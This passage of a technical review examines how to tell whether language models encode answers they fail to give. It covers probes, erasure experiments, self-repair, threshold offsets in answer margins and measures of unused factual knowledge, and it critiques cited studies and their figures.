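Finally, the probe has to work at the position where the model chooses its answer. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on logic questions with the answers true, false and unknown. They trained one probe on the activations at the end of the question and another at the slot where the answer begins. Both were about 97% accurate on familiar vocabulary, but on new vocabulary the probe at the end of the question fell to 61% and the one at the answer slot to 83%. Probing only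 at the end of the question would have underestimated how well the answer could be decoded when the model gave it. In Datta and colleagues' letter counts, probing only at the word would have overestimated this, because the count was easier to decode there than at the answer.

### Erasing a property from the activations

If a model uses a property, erasing the property from its activations should change its outputs. In the toy network, erasing the third number would not change the outputs, because the unembedding does not use it.

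Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations, then removed the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this until no linear classifier did better than guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the modified activations.

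Probes on BERT's last layer identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Erasing this information barely changed the model's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%, but erasing detailed part-of-speech tags reduced it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property harmed word prediction.

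The result for phrases applies only to the last layer. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing phrase boundaries did the most damage in layers 5 to 7. BERT may therefore have finished using the boundaries before the last layer.

Any large change to the activations can harm a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties and found that the original erasure method often failed this comparison. They also tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, based on the average activation for that label, and LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly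 after each kind of removal, compared with 94.1% before any removal.

| Removal | Grammatical relations | Detailed part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Equal number of random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Equal number of random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
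| Equal number of random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, the original method did less damage than random removal. It used 779 and 765 projections on vectors of 768 numbers, so little other information could remain. The more precise methods show that BERT uses all three properties, but much less than Elazar and colleagues' original experiment suggested. For detailed part of speech, the loss was 23 to 29 points, compared with 82 in the original experiment.

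A drop larger than the random one still doesn't prove that the model used the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the property's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose one number in the activations represents how many i's a word has and another represents its length. Long words with many i's have the vector (1, 1), and short words with few have (−1, −1). The count alone separates the two groups, but the classifier with the widest margin uses the direction (1, 1). Erasing that direction turns both vectors into (0, 0), which removes the length along with the count. A model that answers from length alone would then fail, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had been using the count.

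Removing random directions seldom removes length so completely, so the random control would not detect this problem. Elazar and colleagues use another control, in which they give the erased labels back to the model, retrain its output stage and check whether performance returns. This helps, but if count and length are strongly correlated, the restored counts can partly substitute for the missing lengths. Training the probe on data in which count and length vary independently is more reliable.

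### What a null result can hide

If removing information from a model doesn't change its output, the model may not need that information, or it may have another copy. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn, and probes on later layers recovered it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Some of the information must have survived in a form that linear classifiers missed, and later layers made it readable again.

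The compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about can also hide an effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, a later one took over part of the disabled layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports similar compensation for single attention heads across model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

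A backup can be impossible to detect by removing one component at a time. Suppose the main component adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and a backup adds 2 only when the main one is missing. Removing just the backup has no effect, and neither does removing an irrelevant component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measurements on the intact model aren't always enough to distinguish the two, and proposes removing the main component first. Removing the backup then lowers the logit by 2, while removing the irrelevant component still has no effect.

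Many units can also share one piece of information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model with an unusual MLP design. Some of the model's units distinguish grammatical words like "the" from content words. Disabling one of these units changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the direction that the units share did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size.

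Accuracy can also miss an effect, because the margin between answers can shift without changing the model's answer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) therefore recommends a continuous measure such as log-probability, along with matched control heads and data not used to select the heads. It applies these requirements to both positive and null results.

### Removing a shared correctness signal

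*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports one of the broadest null results, covering 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Usama and Chang trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

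Usama and Chang then removed the directions that best predicted correctness from the models' activations. Only 1.5% of predictions changed. They conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it to produce answers.

This first test was very small, because only 5 of the 800 problems were solved by all 14 models in the main group. If each model was tested on those five, 1.5% is about one of 70 predictions. The follow-up tested eight models on 60 to 100 problems each, using problems that at least 10 of the 14 models had solved. On average, 5.5% of predictions changed, with a range from 3% to 7%.

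The larger test still can't show that models ignore *answers* they encode. The probe predicted whether a model would be right, so it could have been detecting difficulty, and removing a signal of difficulty wouldn't necessarily change any answer. The tested model had also solved every problem in the follow-up, whereas the encoding-use gap concerns the problems a model gets wrong. Problems that most models solve probably have large margins too, and counting changed answers misses any effect that doesn't push a margin past zero. Usama and Chang report no comparison with random directions, so even the 5.5% may not be specific to correctness.

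### The minimum evidence for each claim

To claim that a model *encodes* an answer, researchers need a simple probe that works on held-out structures and beats both a control probe and text-only predictors. The data must vary the answer independently of length, position and difficulty. If the claim concerns the model's mistakes, the probe must also be accurate on the questions the model gets wrong, since a high overall score could come mostly from the ones it gets right. Datta and colleagues' letter-count probes only partly meet this standard, and Venkatesh's apple probes don't.

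To claim that an answer is *encoded but unused*, researchers need a null result from a test that could have detected its use. They should erase the answer, check with new probes that later layers don't recover it, and show that the margins move no more than after an equally large random removal. They should then run the same erasure on a task where the model does use the information. If nothing changes there either, the method is too weak to support the claim. They also need to look for backups and state how large an effect their sample could have missed. Even then, the claim covers only the layers, positions and task they tested.

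To show *suppression*, a study must establish that the answer is encoded and that removing a particular component raises the right answer's logit relative to its rivals, on held-out questions the model gets wrong, by more than removing comparable components does. A logit-lens curve isn't enough, partly because the lens can overstate what a late layer does to the answer. A drop in the leading answer's score isn't enough either, because *The Hydra Effect* found that late MLPs routinely lower the score of whichever token is most probable. The same measurement is therefore also needed on questions the model answers correctly.

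A component that suppresses the right answer by penalizing whichever count is right uses the encoded answer, though to the wrong effect, while one that always boosts "1" does not. Activation patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists as resample ablation, can help to distinguish the two. If the right answer is "3" and the component's output is replaced with its output on a prompt whose right answer is "2", a fixed boost for "1" stays the same, while a penalty that follows the count moves from "3" to "2".

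Neither result would show that suppression caused the wrong answer. To show that, researchers must remove the component and find that the right answer returns. They must also count the correct answers that become wrong. In Ait Hou and colleagues' Qwen experiments, the intervention broke more than twice as many answers as it fixed, so counting only the corrections would have been misleading.

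## Finding where the answer is lost

If a model encodes an answer but doesn't give it, the answer must be lost somewhere between the activations and the chosen token. To find out where, Villuri and colleagues measure three things on the same questions: the model's answers, the margin between its two possible answers, and a probe's predictions.

### What each measurement can contain

If h is the model's final vector, and w(YES) and w(NO) are the two answers' rows of the unembedding matrix, the margin is

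margin = h · w(YES) − h · w(NO) = h · (w(YES) − w(NO))

which measures how far h extends in one fixed direction.

In the toy network, the direction for "1" against "3" is (1, −1, 0), so it multiplies the third number, which encodes the count, by zero.

The final vector contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, the margin is a single number, and a forced choice between YES and NO depends only on its sign. Each step can discard information about the right answer but can't add any. When a model's answers are no better than guessing, the margin and the probe together separate three explanations:

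- The threshold is misplaced. The margin ranks the questions well, but nearly all margins are on the same side of zero.
- The readout is misaligned. A probe finds the answer, but the margin hardly ranks the questions, because the unembedding reads a different direction.
- No answer is decodable. The probe and the margin both do poorly.

A model can also have the first two problems at once, and the size of each then matters more than the label.

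### A model that always answers YES

The errors of Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions, come mostly from a misplaced threshold. Its margins (the logit of YES minus the logit of NO) rank valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. But every margin is positive, and their average is 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold and tested it on held-out proof structures, as they had done with the probe. The fitted threshold was always close to 2.93, so the model should answer YES only if the margin is at least that large. Changing this one number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

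The AUC predicts almost exactly this result. Suppose the margins of valid and invalid conclusions form two bell curves of equal width. The best possible threshold is then halfway between them, and

best accuracy = Φ(z(AUC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its inverse. For the margin's AUC of 0.887, this gives 80%. For the probe's 0.964, it gives 90%, which is also the accuracy the probe reached. The probe is therefore about 40 points more accurate than the model's answers. The misplaced threshold accounts for about 31 of these points and the misaligned readout for the other 9.

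The repair works just as well without labelled questions if the threshold is set at the median margin, although this assumes that half the conclusions are valid. Estimating the offset from prompts with meaningless placeholders instead of real content worked poorly (56%), so the offset is not a fixed preference for the word YES. The offset also changes with the wording. A threshold fitted on one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% where the offset differed by two standard deviations.

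It is less clear that the margin encodes logical validity. A probe given only the candidate conclusion still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Many invalid conclusions were negated sentences, which may sound less plausible. By the same formula, plausibility alone could give an accuracy of about 74%, so the repaired model's 81% is not good evidence that it can check a proof. The evidence is better for conclusions that swap the roles in a sentence without changing its words, where the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

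The grid task, in which a model must track an ant's moves, removes this cue because right and wrong endpoints look alike. On long paths, there was almost nothing to decode. On paths of two or three moves, Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES, with an AUC of 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. By the formula, these correspond to best accuracies of about 56% and 65%. A better threshold would therefore recover less than half of what the probe finds, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output logits. The claim fits the 1.7-billion-parameter model better. Its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a new threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

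### Larger models and other prompts

On the logic questions, the threshold problem disappears in the larger Qwen3 models.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice of YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
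| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model does worse than the 4B model in free response because 113 of its 1,200 responses contain neither YES nor NO. Its margins are well centred, so the problem is that it fails to answer in the required form, and reading the margins directly avoids this.

The probe can add little at these sizes. It correctly answered about 52 of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong, but its overall accuracy was only 1.8 points higher than the model's, so it must have missed about 30 questions that the model got right.

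The researchers tested whether the threshold also explains why accuracy depends on the prompt, using five models, three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance when the offset exceeded about two standard deviations. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model whose margins are all positive must score 50% on a balanced test. More informatively, the AUC of the margin varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, so the prompts mostly changed the threshold and had little effect on the ranking.

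Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset is a property of small models that scale removes. A study of a different kind of question suggests that this doesn't hold in general. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters whether it would be wise to use a certain tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule computes how much the tool would help, with zero as the boundary between yes and no. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's rate of YES answers:

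P(YES) = σ(a × (benefit − τ))

Here σ is the logistic function, *a* measures how well the model separates helpful from unhelpful actions, and τ is its threshold. Within model families, *a* increased with size, from 0.34 to 0.58 between the 4B and 32B versions of Qwen3, for example. But two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first tended not to recommend action and the second recommended it too readily. These curves show that ranking and threshold can vary separately in larger models, but Dong and colleagues fitted them only to answers, so they don't show what the activations encode.

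They also reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model biased against acting should switch its answer from NO to YES, while one biased toward the word NO should still answer NO. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly showed a bias toward the word, while the other 12 models tested were still biased against acting. In Villuri and colleagues' version of this test, Qwen3-0.6B still mostly answered YES to the negated question, and its accuracy fell to 38%.

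### Worked examples and inverted margins

Adding worked examples to a prompt often improves a model's answers, and a misplaced threshold could explain why. With four examples, the average margin of Qwen3-0.6B moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and its accuracy rose to 82%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Fitting one threshold and giving four examples therefore led to nearly the same accuracy, mainly by correcting the same offset between the margins and the threshold. The examples also reordered some questions, since the rank correlation between the margins with and without them was 0.79. When the model could reason before it answered, its accuracy reached 90%, more than any threshold could achieve with the original margins.

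No threshold can help if the margins rank the questions backwards. Villuri and colleagues saw this when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not. With one order of the options, the AUC of the 4B model's margin was 0.03, which means the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but with the letters swapped. The researchers call this a failure to connect the verdict with the symbols. Reversing the answers would give high accuracy, whereas a new threshold left it at about 50%.

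*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found inverted margins with ordinary labels. Laubrock asked open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. In most conditions, the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, as a model with a misplaced threshold would. But on short chat messages, the margin of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B had an AUC of about 0.28, while probes on the models' activations typically reached 0.83. (Laubrock reports a different measure of sensitivity, converted here to AUC.) Reversing Gemma's answers wouldn't be a safe fix, because it ranked textbook summaries in the right direction, with an AUC of about 0.68.

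Worked examples in this study improved the ranking of chat messages as well as moving a threshold. Sixteen labelled examples reliably improved the ranking in 8 of 11 model conditions, while two examples hardly helped. The account of few-shot prompting based on Qwen3-0.6B may therefore apply only where the ranking is already good.

It is doubtful that the models encode authorship. Classifiers given only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, and a probe trained on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages backwards. A model that treats long words as a sign of AI writing could be right about one kind of text and wrong about another without computing who wrote it. Laubrock shows that a threshold offset can't explain these errors, but doesn't show that the models encoded a correct verdict and failed to output it.

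### Answers longer than one token

Free text has no single margin, because a correct answer can take many forms. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, then compared probes with ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete. When keyword matching determined which conclusions were correct, the text features reached an AUC of 0.870 on held-out structures and the probes 0.856. When two language models judged correctness instead, the features beat the probes in the 4B model by 12 to 13 points. The models writing the conclusions often failed by producing fragments, which are easy to recognise without the activations. Before the answer began, four measures of question difficulty also outperformed every probe. The activations may still encode answers that the models don't write, but this kind of experiment can't show it.

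Some benchmarks score a fixed set of answers instead of free text. The evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Yan and colleagues used this method for the logic questions, with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", each followed by a closing tag. On unfamiliar wordings, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 questions and scored 33%. A probe at the slot where the answer begins was 83% accurate, and comparing the logits of the three labels there gave 57%.

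The closing tag could introduce such a bias. For example, if its log-probability is −1 after "unknown" but −4 after "true", every question's total moves three points toward "unknown", whatever the label logits were. The researchers found the same collapse when they averaged the log-probabilities instead of adding them, so answer length doesn't explain it.

Their correction adds a fixed offset to the score of each label. They choose the offsets so that the model gives each answer about a third of the time, which requires example questions but not their correct answers. In one case where "true" was correct, the scores were:

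| | "true" | "unknown" | "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | −5.89 | −3.49 | −6.18 |
| Amount added | 3.25 | 0 | 1.55 |
| After the correction | −2.64 | −3.49 | −4.63 |

This correction is the three-answer version of moving a threshold. It raised accuracy from 33% to 60%, correcting 371 wrong answers and making 102 right answers wrong. With offsets fitted on just 25 questions, accuracy still averaged 58%. The corrected totals were slightly more accurate than the uncorrected label logits, so adding up the tokens seems to have shifted the scores without destroying much information. The probe was still 23 points more accurate than the correction. That gap must come from distortions that differ from question to question, which a fixed offset can't remove.

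In Pythia-12B, probes beat the whole-string scores by about 13 points on the same kind of question, but the offsets added less than half a point. Yan and colleagues take this small gain to mean that the scores contain no hidden ranking to recover. Together with the probe result, the small gain fits a weak, misaligned readout. The offset method assumes that the evaluator knows how common each answer is. All of their test sets were balanced, and the right offsets would be harder to find for unbalanced ones.

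### Answers that arrive too weakly

A model may fail to carry an answer to the position where it responds, even when the prompt states that answer outright. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors procedural hallucinations. In one of the paper's tasks, the prompt assigns "apple" to KEY1 and later "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each, then asks for KEY1. The filler repeats the competing word twelve times. The model should choose the right word from about 50 candidates.

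Two margins distinguish the ways a model can fail to give the right answer. The *gate margin* is the highest logit of any candidate answer minus the highest logit of any other token. If it is negative, the model outputs something that isn't a candidate, like the 8B model's responses without YES or NO. The *value margin* is the logit of the right candidate minus the highest logit of any wrong candidate. If only the value margin is negative, the model outputs a wrong candidate.

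Which of the two failures is more common depends heavily on the filler. At a distance of 512 tokens, about 98% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were wrong candidates when the filler repeated the competing word. When the filler repeated a single neutral token instead, 99% of the errors were outputs outside the candidate list.

When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong candidate, a probe on its final layer identified the right one 73.9% of the time at a distance of 256 tokens, but only 39.0% of the time at 512. A probe on a middle layer identified it 8.3% of the time at 256 tokens. The correct value therefore seems to reach the answer position late in the network, and less reliably over longer distances. If the probe finds the value there, the readout has scored the wrong candidate higher even though the right one was available, whereas a failed probe may mean that the value never arrived.

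Karim and colleagues compare the probe with a chance level of 2%, which is too low a baseline. A probe that detects which two words the prompt assigns, without linking either to its key, could be right about half the time. The 73.9% result is above that level, but the 39.0% result is not.

They also propose to measure *routing efficiency*, the information about the right value in the model's choice divided by the information about it in the model's final vector. They estimate the information in the choice from accuracy, which gives only a lower bound. If a model always swaps two answers, for example, its accuracy is zero, but the right answer can still be inferred perfectly from its choices. The inverted margins show that something close to this happens.

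Restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. But this puts the right word close to the question, so a model that just copies the most recent assignment would also succeed. The researchers describe a control that restates the wrong value but report no results for it. On a more natural task with notes, restatement at 2,048 tokens raised accuracy from 82% to 100% in Gemma 2 9B and from 43% to 60% in Llama 3.1 8B. Restating a fact can therefore be useful even though it doesn't show why the model failed without it.

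### Where an overriding layer fits

The three diagnoses describe what has happened to the information, not which component caused it. A late layer that overrides the right answer could cause any of the three, and a late MLP may do this when models count apples. As an invented example, suppose that just before such a layer, two valid conclusions have margins of 2 and 1, and two invalid ones have margins of −1 and −2.

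| What the layer adds to the margins | Valid | Invalid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 1 | −1, −2 | All answers right |
| 5 each time | 7, 6 | 4, 3 | Perfect ranking, but always YES |
| 3, −3, 3 and −3 | 5, −2 | 2, −5 | Ranking damaged, AUC 0.75 |
| −1.5 times the margin | −1, −0.5 | 0.5, 1 | Ranking inverted, all answers wrong |

A fixed bias appears as a misplaced threshold. A layer damages the ranking if it responds to something unrelated or penalises the right answer, but a probe may still find the answer in the activations. If the layer also erases the answer from the activations, a probe on the last layer fails and the model seems to have no decodable answer. Probing earlier layers can show that it does.

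*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests counting in six open models, including gpt-oss-120b. It fits linear readouts on counts that each model handles reliably. For larger counts, the readout at the earliest layer tested still rises with the true count, but the readout at the last layer falls. The last layers may be reversing the order of the counts, or a readout fitted on small counts may not apply to large ones.

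Karim and colleagues blame late MLPs more directly. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in their filler, which was either random tokens or the competing word, and copied activations from the random-filler run into the other. Copying the last MLP's output moved the margin away from the right answer by about 20% of the distance between the two runs in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 19% in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, it moved the margin 7% toward the right answer. The Qwen and Gemma results don't show that the MLP caused the errors. *The Hydra Effect* found that late MLPs tend to lower whichever token is leading, and in the run with random filler, that should usually be the right answer. The copied output would then lower the right answer even if the MLP didn't contribute to the original error. Removing the MLP from the failing run would be a better test.

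### From symptom to repair

Researchers should first check whether the model gives an answer in the required form, since the margin between two answers means little if the model outputs neither. They can then measure the margin, which requires only output scores, and turn to probes if the margin ranks the questions poorly. The table lists the repairs to try first for each result. Most of these tests are artificial and were run on models below 13 billion parameters, so a repair that works on them may not work elsewhere.

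| Symptom | Test | Indicated repair |
|---|---|---|
| The output isn't one of the allowed answers | Gate margin below zero | Restrict the choice to the allowed answers |
| One answer dominates | Margin has a high AUC but a large offset | Fit a threshold for each prompt format |
| One label dominates when whole strings are scored | Label offsets fitted without correct answers raise accuracy on new questions | Keep the offsets, or score only the first token of each label if that works better |
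| Accuracy stays low at every threshold | Probe does well at the answer position, margin AUC near 0.5 | Change the activations, for example by steering, or retrain the readout |
| Answers are systematically reversed | Margin AUC well below 0.5 | Use meaningful labels; reverse the answers only if the inversion holds on new data |
| Accuracy falls with distance from the relevant fact | Probe does well where the fact appears but poorly at the answer position | Restate the fact near the question |
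| The right answer loses its lead in a late layer | Removing the component restores it on held-out errors and breaks few correct answers | Weaken or retrain that component |
| Neither margin nor probe beats simple baselines | Probes at several layers and positions find nothing | Allow more reasoning, train on the task or use an outside tool |

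## How much knowledge goes unused, and how much reasoning recovers

Counting and logic tests don't show how much factual information a model fails to use when it answers ordinary questions. To measure that, researchers have to define what it means for a model to "know" a fact, and recent studies use different definitions.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers, not by the one answer it gives. For each question, they collect correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and a scoring method gives every answer a number. Then

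K = pairs with the correct answer scored higher / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

K is similar to an AUC computed within a single question. An *external* scoring method may use only the model's output probabilities. The external methods tested were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The *internal* method is a linear probe on the activations after the model has read the question and a candidate answer. A model has "hidden knowledge" if the probe's average K is clearly higher than that of every external method.

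One of their questions for Gemma 2 9B is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The question has two correct candidate answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
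| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

When the candidates are ranked by answer probability, "Volvo" is above three of the four wrong ones and "Volvo Buses" is above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is a perfect 1. But K measures only the order of the candidates, and the probe gives each of them less than a 50% chance of being correct, so it would reject both correct answers if used as a yes-no classifier.

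The full experiment used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe's K exceeded that of the best external method by 14% in Llama 3 8B, 48% in Mistral 7B and 57% in Gemma 2 9B, an average of 40%. These differences are relative, so if the best external method had a K of 0.5, a 40% gap would put the probe at 0.7. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

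The "True" method was always the best external method, and it explains Llama's small gap. Asking a model to check a candidate answer can therefore recover some of what it leaves out of its own answers, without a probe.

It is also unclear how much of the probe's advantage is specific to the model under test. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared classifiers that predict a model's correctness from its own activations with classifiers that predict it from another model's. On questions where the models disagreed, using a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual tasks and none in mathematical reasoning. Ranking Gemma's candidate answers with a probe on Llama would similarly test the 40% figure.

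### Answers that never come up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in those samples. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models can "perfectly know" answers that they practically never generate.

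Part of this result may have another explanation. The probe's training examples paired a correct answer from greedy decoding with a wrong one sampled at high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The probe could therefore have learned to give odd-looking answers lower scores. In the test, the reference answer was a clean name from a database and the other candidates were random samples, so the probe may have favoured the reference answer regardless of what the activations encoded about the fact. The researchers kept the test entities out of the training data, which stops the probe from memorising facts but doesn't remove this advantage. Adding a wrong name from the same database to the candidates would show how often the probe ranks a clean name first even when it is wrong.

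Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe failed to pick a correct answer on nearly half of those questions. Adding the missing reference answers to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%, but that requires someone to supply the answers first.

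### Facts a model can complete but not recall

Outside researchers usually can't inspect the activations of commercial models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore use only a model's outputs to test whether it has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. One example is the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, they give the model the source text up to the word "Boardwalk" and have it continue, or they give it the text before the final sentence and add a question. To test recall, they remove the text and ask four questions, two about where Oasis first played and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk.

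The model answers each item eight times and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes *at least one* of the two tasks with context, and as known if it passes *all four* questions. "Encoded" here doesn't mean that a probe can decode the fact, so "reproducible" is a more exact word for it. The researchers measure reproducibility without reasoning, and recall both with and without it ("thinking" in the paper). This gives five profiles:

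- Encoding failure: the fact is neither reproducible nor known.
- Recall failure: it is reproducible but not known, even with reasoning.
- Direct recall: it is reproducible and known without reasoning.
- Recall with thinking: it is reproducible but known only with reasoning.
- Inference without encoding: it isn't reproducible, but the model answers correctly with reasoning.

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten items for each fact, including four multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated and filtered the items using web search, and a manual check removed fewer than 2% of the facts. The researchers tested 13 models, from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and collected over 4 million answers.

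Larger models could reproduce far more of the facts. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the most capable models tested, could reproduce 95% to 98%. But without reasoning, these two models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts, and with reasoning they still failed to recall 11% to 12%.

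Many of the recall failures involved rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro reproduced 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. Of the facts it could reproduce, it directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most-visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited. Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of reproducible facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than those in the original direction, so the models had some link between the two entities in both directions.

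The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact needs one success to count as stored and four to count as known. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any item, with or without context, and the items were independent. Then

encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known: 0.9⁴ = 66%

If items about the same fact were independent, the gap would be as large as reported even if context made no difference. They aren't independent, so the actual effect is smaller. GPT-5 still missed 17% of reproducible facts when only the direct questions counted, which suggests a real recall problem remains under a less demanding rule.

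### Right answers among the top tokens

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, look for the correct answer among the tokens with the highest logits:

Hits@k = questions with a match among the top k tokens / all questions

Researchers asked nine open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters about facts from DBpedia (general knowledge), IMDB (films) and Goodreads (books). On DBpedia, Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% when only its top token counted and 57.9% when any of its top five did. The researchers infer that models store much more than their answers show.

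However, a match requires only three consecutive characters in common with the correct answer, so the token "the" matches "Netherlands" and "ing" matches "Washington". Accidental matches become more common as the measure includes more tokens. Counting matches with wrong answers of the same type would show how often they happen. Even the score for the top token looks inflated, because the same model answered only 5% to 10% of DBpedia questions correctly in the paper's test of greedy decoding.

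That test estimates more directly what the output scores contain. The prompts let the models answer "unsure", and the researchers then blocked the tokens for that reply. On the most common DBpedia entities, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% in Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% in Llama 3 70B. On common film questions, the 8B model gained less than a percentage point. The option to decline hides some correct answers, but far fewer than the jump from 17.2% to 57.9% suggests.

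### Grammar that a model applies but doesn't state

A model can also assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones without being able to identify the grammatical ones when asked. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested this on 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one inflection, such as "Many details remain" and "Many details remains". In the direct test, the model succeeds if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the explicit test, it is asked which sentence is correct and has to answer "1" or "2". The gap is direct accuracy minus explicit accuracy.

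In the seven languages with the most web text, the gap in Gemma 3 models without instruction tuning narrowed from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion. Chen and Jumelet treat these figures as a baseline for unfamiliarity with the question format. Direct accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a gap of 0.473 means that the smallest model scored at most 52.7% on the explicit test, which is close to guessing. It may have been unable to follow the instruction. In the instruction-tuned models, the gap narrowed from 0.228 to 0.038.

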